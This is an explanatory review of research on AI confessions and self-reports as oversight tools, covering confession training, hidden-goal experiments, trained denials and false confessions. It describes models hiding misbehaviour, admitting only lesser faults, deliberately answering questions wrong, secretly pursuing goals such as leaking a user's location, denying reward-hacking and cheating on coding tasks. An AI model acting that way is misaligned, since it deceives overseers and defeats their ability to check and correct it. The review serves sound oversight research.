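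Barak and colleagues found that models fail to confess more often when they are confused than when they misbehave intentionally. The blogger abhishuoza found a similar pattern in small models without confession training. Most of their incorrect confessions about sentence lengths disappeared when the prompt told them to number every word before filling in the report. Confessions may therefore work better for deliberate cheating than for honest mistakes, and an overseer can make confessions about honest mistakes more accurate by requiring the model to write out its check as well as its verdict.

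An AI that has broken two rules might admit only the less serious violation. Barak and colleagues argue that a judge can verify an admitted fault more easily than it can search a whole answer for faults. This also makes a partial confession attractive, because the judge can easily confirm the admitted fault but has to find the other one without help. The reward for completeness helps only if the judge notices the omission.

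An AI also has less incentive to be honest if it is penalised for what it admits. If the judge accepts 95% of honest admissions and 50% of false denials, honesty earns a higher expected reward only while the penalty for an admission is less than 45% of the reward. Developers would create such a penalty if they used confessions to train away the misbehaviour that the AI admitted. *ML Safety Newsletter* warns that this kind of training favours AIs that behave well and admit their faults, but also AIs that behave badly and hide it. Developers have good reason to want to use the information, however. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases in which its models had hidden mistakes or made up data.

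### What the form doesn't ask

Barak and colleagues acknowledge that, because confessions have a rigid structure, a model may give honest answers to the overseer's questions "but not to questions we did not know to ask for". The model writes the list of objectives itself, so the form is more open than a list of closed questions, but every entry concerns whether the answer met an objective. Suppose a coding agent makes a requested change and notices that an unrelated part of the program stores passwords without encryption. If no instruction covers this, the agent's confession can be complete and accurate without mentioning it. In free prose, the agent might have included a warning.

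A perfect lie detector wouldn't remove this limit, because it would assess only what the model asserts, as researchers point out on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog.

A model's reasoning isn't limited to answering a fixed set of questions, so it can reveal things that an overseer didn't think to ask about. In the arithmetic test that MIT Technology Review described, the model stated in its reasoning both its plan to answer five questions incorrectly and its motive. In the part of its confession that the article quotes, it admitted the plan but didn't mention the motive.

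A model's written reasoning can also be incomplete. Dietz and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time. Barak and colleagues therefore see confessions and reasoning as complementary. Training rewards confessions for honesty, but it shapes reasoning only according to whether the reasoning helps with the task. Confessions also work when the model writes no reasoning, and they could remain useful if future models reason in a form that people can't read.

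Barak and colleagues also tested how well a monitoring model could detect properties of a model's behaviour from its reasoning, its confession or both. The monitor often did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though confessions helped in some cases. Several of the tests asked whether a hint or bias had influenced the answer. A model can follow a hint without breaking any instruction, so it has no reason to mention the hint on a form about compliance. The confessions may therefore have been accurate but lacked the information the monitor needed.

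### From small admissions to hidden goals

OpenAI's tests gave the model reasons to misbehave, but little reason to deny it afterwards. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2026) tested a model that had been told to keep a secret. The researchers first trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about 385 school-level questions. The model answered correctly in half of the conversations and incorrectly in the other half. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly. The training data did not mention hidden goals.

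They then gave the model long tasks, each with a hidden objective, and told it to keep that objective confidential. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, even though this was far more expensive. In another, it organised a day trip while secretly sharing the user's location with an outside email address. After each task, the model had to choose between saying it had hidden goals and saying it had none.

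The original model always denied having hidden goals. The trained model nearly always admitted them, and when it had none, it claimed to have them no more than 1% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden goals it admitted with the share of its admissions that were true, was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original model. The training did not stop the model from pursuing the hidden goals or make them easier for a separate monitor to detect.

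Getting the model to describe a hidden goal was harder. Li and colleagues divided each goal into three details. Across the four tasks, the trained model revealed 28% to 100% of these details, while the original model revealed none. The most effective interrogation began with a choice between two statements, then asked the model to complete a sentence about its secret objective, and then asked open questions. When the researchers left out the choice between statements and made the next question more open, the model denied or refused more often.

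A restricted question can therefore lead to a fuller report, perhaps because the model stays consistent with its first admission. But the restriction helped only after training had led the model to admit something. The original model went through the same sequence and revealed nothing.

The trained model's admissions also depended on the question. It often admitted that it was not following its guidelines or being fully transparent, but it was less likely to admit that its behaviour could cause harm. Booking expensive flights is not obviously harmful, and Li and colleagues suspect that models have learned to avoid describing themselves as harmful. An overseer who asked only about harm would have missed hidden goals that the same model admitted when asked about them directly.

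The method worked only when the training also taught the model to give the wrong answers that it then admitted. When Li and colleagues trained only the admissions, the model revealed no details of its hidden goals. The admissions also had to match what the model believed. In one version, the model learned to label its false answers as false even though it believed they were true, and most of the benefit disappeared. The model therefore apparently needs to practise reporting what it believes.

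Teaching a model to give wrong answers can make it less accurate. Chaurasia, Tan and Li, in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on*, tested models on factual questions that GPT-4.1 had answered correctly. A model trained with the original method got 43% of them wrong, compared with 9% for GPT-4.1 on a retest. When the training used GPT-4.1's own mistakes instead of wrong answers from elsewhere, the error rate was 11%, but the model's honesty no longer carried over well to other situations.

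In one test, the researchers told the models to defend a given answer and conceal any mistake. The model trained on outside errors confessed 48 percentage points more often when the answer was wrong than when it was right. For the model trained on its own errors, the gap was only 5 points, about the same as for GPT-4.1. Chaurasia and colleagues conclude that the original method is suitable only for auditing. Li and colleagues tried auditing this way by having the trained copy answer questions about tasks that ordinary GPT-4.1 had done. The copy revealed less than when it had done the tasks itself, but still far more than GPT-4.1 did.

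Some of the admissions may reflect disobedience rather than honesty. The order to keep the goal secret was in the system prompt, and the training made the model less likely to follow the system prompt when it conflicted with the user's instructions (61% of cases, down from 72%). Li and colleagues think this contributed to the admissions but was probably not the main cause.

They also caution that their results might not apply to goals that a model acquires in training. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) examines models whose behaviour changed broadly after training on narrow examples. It distinguishes reports that repeat an example, such as "I can say that moon is made of cheese", from reports that name the general behaviour, such as "I give false information". An auditor who has the training data learns something new only from the second kind. Models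 without self-report training gave no correct reports of either kind, while models with it gave some of the second kind. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to call a reporting tool while they were misbehaving, which made their misbehaviour much less likely to go undetected.

### Trained denials and false confessions

A model trained to deny misconduct can do so however the overseer asks. Dietz and colleagues studied a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit made-up flaws in a reward model, for example by mentioning countries' populations where they weren't relevant. The model had also learned in training never to admit this. When the researchers asked it to review its own answers, it admitted nothing.

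They then trained a small set of additional weights that become active only after the model has finished its answer. With these weights, the model wrote a review ending in a verdict of pass or fail. It flagged 96.6% of the answers that exploited a flaw and correctly passed 95.3% of the others. An ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which had never learned about the made-up flaws, flagged only 46.1%. The trained model evidently had the relevant knowledge already, but questions alone did not elicit it.

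Confession training doesn't guarantee that a model will stay honest when directly ordered to lie. Abhishuoza tried a small version of OpenAI's method on Qwen3-8B, with a reward based on actual word counts rather than a judge's opinion. The model still confessed honestly when told that a reviewer liked confident answers, or that failed answers would count against it. But when ordered to claim full compliance regardless of the truth, it admitted only about 3% of its failures.

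Pressing harder for admissions can also produce false ones. In *Did you lie?* (2026), an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B confessed to four traits that nobody had trained into it, such as making up citations, in 17.5% to 20% of answers to relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so in 0% to 2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) reports that confession rates among 14 models with implanted quirks varied greatly with the wording of the question. In the same paper, a control model with no implanted quirk gave a specific and sinister confession whose details came largely from the question.

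Asking a model in advance how it would behave may be no more reliable. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) asked five models whether they would take shortcuts in a series of dilemmas, then gave them impossible coding tasks in 600 trials. Across 15 combinations of model and pressure level, the models' stated willingness was only weakly related to how often they cheated (a correlation of 0.30, which could easily be chance). An overseer can at least check a confession about finished work against the work itself, by counting the words in the sentence it names or looking for the line that set the timer to zero.
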